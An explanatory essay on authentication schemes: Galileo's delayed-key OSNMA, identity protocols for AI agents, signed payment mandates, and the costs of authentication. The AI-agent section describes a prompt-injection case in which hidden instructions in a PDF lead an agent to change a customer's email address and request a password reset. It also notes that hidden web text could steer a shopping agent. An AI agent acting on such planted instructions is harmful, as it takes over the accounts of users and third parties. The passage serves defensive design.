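Galileo can spare only about 20 bits a second for authentication. An ordinary 512-bit digital signature would take about 26 seconds to send, so signing every message from every satellite separately would use up nearly all of that capacity. Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, mostly uses short tags instead. A satellite calculates each tag from the message and a secret key, and a receiver that has the key can repeat the calculation. But a public service can't give every receiver a secret key, because any owner could then use it to forge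 tags.

OSNMA solves this by releasing each key late. The operators first generate a chain of keys with a one-way function h, which is easy to calculate and impractical to reverse:

K₀ = h(K₁), K₁ = h(K₂), K₂ = h(K₃), …

They sign K₀ with an ordinary digital signature and then use the other keys in order. For example, a satellite sends a message with a tag made from K₁ and broadcasts K₁ about 30 seconds later. The receiver, which has stored the message and the tag, checks that h(K₁) equals the signed K₀ and then recalculates the tag. A forger learns K₁ too late to use it and can't work out K₂ from it.

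The receiver needs a roughly accurate clock that doesn't depend on the signal it is checking. If a synthetic could set that clock back by more than 30 seconds, it could forge a message with a key that was already public, and the receiver would treat the message as having arrived before the key's release.

OSNMA also leaves the arrival times unprotected. A radio signal covers about 300 metres in a microsecond, so an attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with small delays can shift the calculated position while every tag remains valid. This is the same kind of relay attack as the one on Dana's badge, but distance bounding doesn't help here because the receiver can't send the satellite a challenge. An attacker can also jam Galileo, and if the receiver then switches to unauthenticated GPS, the attacker can bypass the tags. A receiver can reduce these risks by comparing its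 calculated position with data from motion sensors and by checking for sudden changes in signal strength or time.

Existing receivers benefit only if their software supports OSNMA and their owners have a genuine copy of Galileo's public key. Each manufacturer decides what its receivers do with a message that fails authentication. The effect on attacks is hard to measure because a receiver can ignore a forged message without reporting it, and attackers who switch to replaying signals would still be counted in spoofing incidents.

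### Identity for AI agents

Developers of AI agents are adding authentication earlier than the designers of email did, though most of it is optional. A2A, a protocol Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different developers give one another tasks. Each agent publishes an "agent card" with its name, address, skills and accepted login methods, and its developer can sign the card. Readers can then detect any later change to the card, if they have a reliable way to learn whose key signed it. The signature can still be valid when the card lists a skill the agent lacks.

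The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. For tools on the web it can use OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons. The user logs in and approves certain kinds of access, an authorization server issues a token, and the agent sends the token to the tool. Since a June 2025 revision, a tool must accept only tokens issued for it and must not pass them on to another service. This limits one kind of confused deputy, in which a tool uses a token somewhere the user never intended.

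Authentication doesn't stop another kind of attack. In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), the engineer Nik Kale describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a PDF. Hidden instructions in the file lead the agent to change a customer's email address to the attacker's and request a password reset. Every token is valid and the agent has permission for each step, but the user asked only for a summary. Kale proposes that ordinary software, not the language model, sign a record of the operation the user requested. Each tool would then refuse any operation that doesn't match the record. A change of address would be a separate draft that needs confirmation.

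This would probably stop the attack in Kale's example, because "summarise" and "change address" are easy to tell apart. It would help less with "deal with my inbox", which might legitimately involve almost any operation. A person or program also has to translate the user's words into an operation, and if a language model does this, an attacker can try to influence the translation.

Programs that visit websites traditionally give their own names in a line called User-Agent, so any scraper can claim to be Google's crawler. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes a public key and the program signs its requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has used such signatures since 2025. The signature identifies the operator, so the website's owner knows whom to blame or block, but it doesn't show what the program will do with the page or which user sent it.

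The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on signed bot requests. Participants have also submitted drafts on agent authorization, and Kale mentions one that covers agents working across several organisations. IETF drafts are proposals, and many never become standards. In the United States, NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 on applying existing identity and authorization standards to AI agents, and asked companies for comments. Much of this work adapts older methods such as OAuth. This is sensible because the difficult part is deciding what an agent may do for whom, which new cryptography wouldn't settle.

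### One purchase, signature by signature

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates to show that a person authorised a purchase. Suppose Dana is allergic to latex and asks a shopping agent to find a latex-free seat cushion for less than £60. The agent finds one for £48. Under the September 2025 version of AP2, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

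| Step | Who acts | What the signature or approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop signs the cart | This cushion, at £48, with delivery by Friday |
| 2 | Dana reads the cart and her phone signs it | The same cart, and payment from her chosen card |
| 3 | Her bank approves the payment | £48 to this shop, with a note that an agent took part |

The shop can check that nobody has changed the cart since the shop signed it, that someone approved it with a key registered to Dana, and that the bank will pay. If the agent had tried to order ten cushions, the signatures wouldn't match the order. The shop still relies on whoever registered the key to Dana, and it can't tell whether a thief has unlocked her phone.

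But suppose the shop's product page falsely describes the cushion as latex-free. The agent believes the page and Dana believes the agent. Every signature is valid, but that doesn't stop the false claim, just as a valid signature did not stop the one about connreef. The mandates may help Dana get a refund afterwards. If the cart that the shop signed includes the words "latex-free", she has good evidence. If the words appear only on the product page, the shop can change the page, and her signed cart will contain nothing about latex.

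Dana could also sign a mandate in advance, allowing the agent to buy a suitable cushion while she is asleep. The shop could then check the price against her £60 limit, but not whether hidden text on a web page had led the agent to choose a bad cushion at £59.

Some designers try to counter false descriptions by delaying payment. *SoK* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes a protocol that holds the buyer's money until a third agent has judged whether the seller delivered what it promised. This adds the verification step that AP2's signatures lack, but an attacker can then try to deceive or take over the third agent. In early 2026, the survey classed AP2 as a research proposal without a widely adopted implementation and rated as more mature a rival backed by the payments company Stripe. None of these systems yet has a before-and-after record like the ones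 for email and phone calls.

### What the checks cost

Somebody has to issue, store, replace and cancel keys. US phone companies pay between $450 and $97,500 a year to take part in STIR/SHAKEN, on top of what they spend on their own equipment and staff. A company that loses its token over a late payment may wait up to five working days to get it back. Owners of email domains have to keep their lists of servers current. If nobody adds a new payroll supplier to the list, its messages may go to the spam folder.

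Delays can be part of the design. An OSNMA receiver waits about half a minute before it can trust a new message. That wait is harmless for data about a satellite's orbit, but a message delayed that long would be useless for braking a car. Other delays come from the authority. During the 2025 US government shutdown, officials stopped updating the databases used to check phone companies, so new applicants couldn't join until the government reopened.

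Signatures can also prove more than the signer wanted. DKIM is meant to help mail servers, but its signatures stay in stored messages, and in 2016 people used them to confirm that leaked emails from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, were genuine. Some cryptographers have proposed that mail companies regularly publish their old private keys so that old signatures would no longer prove anything. Checking signers also requires personal data. Under the FCC's proposals, phone companies would collect copies of government identity documents from the owners and managers of companies that send them calls, and these collections would be valuable to thieves.

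People without the right credentials can lose service even though they have done nothing wrong. Convo, which provides sign-language interpreters for Deaf callers, told the FCC that its users' calls might get grade C and that other companies might then block them or label them as spam. Mailing lists have a similar problem with DMARC, because they forward messages from their own servers and often change the text, which can make a legitimate email fail both SPF and DKIM.

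The most serious failures begin with the issuer. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and created hundreds of false ones. Somebody used a false Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran, whose browsers accepted it because they trusted DigiNotar. Before the break-in was known, even a user who checked for a valid certificate would have been deceived. Browser makers then stopped trusting any DigiNotar certificate, so honest customers, including Dutch government services, had to replace theirs in a hurry.

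### Doors that can stay open

These costs make it reasonable to leave some systems without authentication. Suppose 1,000 people a day use a hospital canteen, and outsiders take about £100 worth of food a month. A badge reader that wrongly refuses one person in 200 would stop five honest people a day, or 150 a month. If each refusal takes five minutes of staff time at £15 an hour, the reader would cost £187.50 a month, plus its purchase price, to save at most £100. Leaving the canteen open is cheaper and also lets patients' visitors use it.

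Refusing an honest emergency caller does far more harm than answering a false one. The FCC's rules forbid phone companies to block a call to 911 unless they know without a doubt that it is unlawful. A missing signature or a poor grade would not be enough. Public web pages are another good candidate for access without authentication. A site may need to limit how fast programs read it, but admitting only programs with recognised keys would shut out small search engines, researchers and archives along with the scrapers.

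An open system stays low-risk only while no other machine relies on it. If the canteen's robot counts people as they come in and the canteen uses the count only to order sandwiches, a false count wastes some food. If an engineer later connects that count to the fire evacuation system, a synthetic that walks in and out all morning could send firefighters into a burning building to look for people who were never there.
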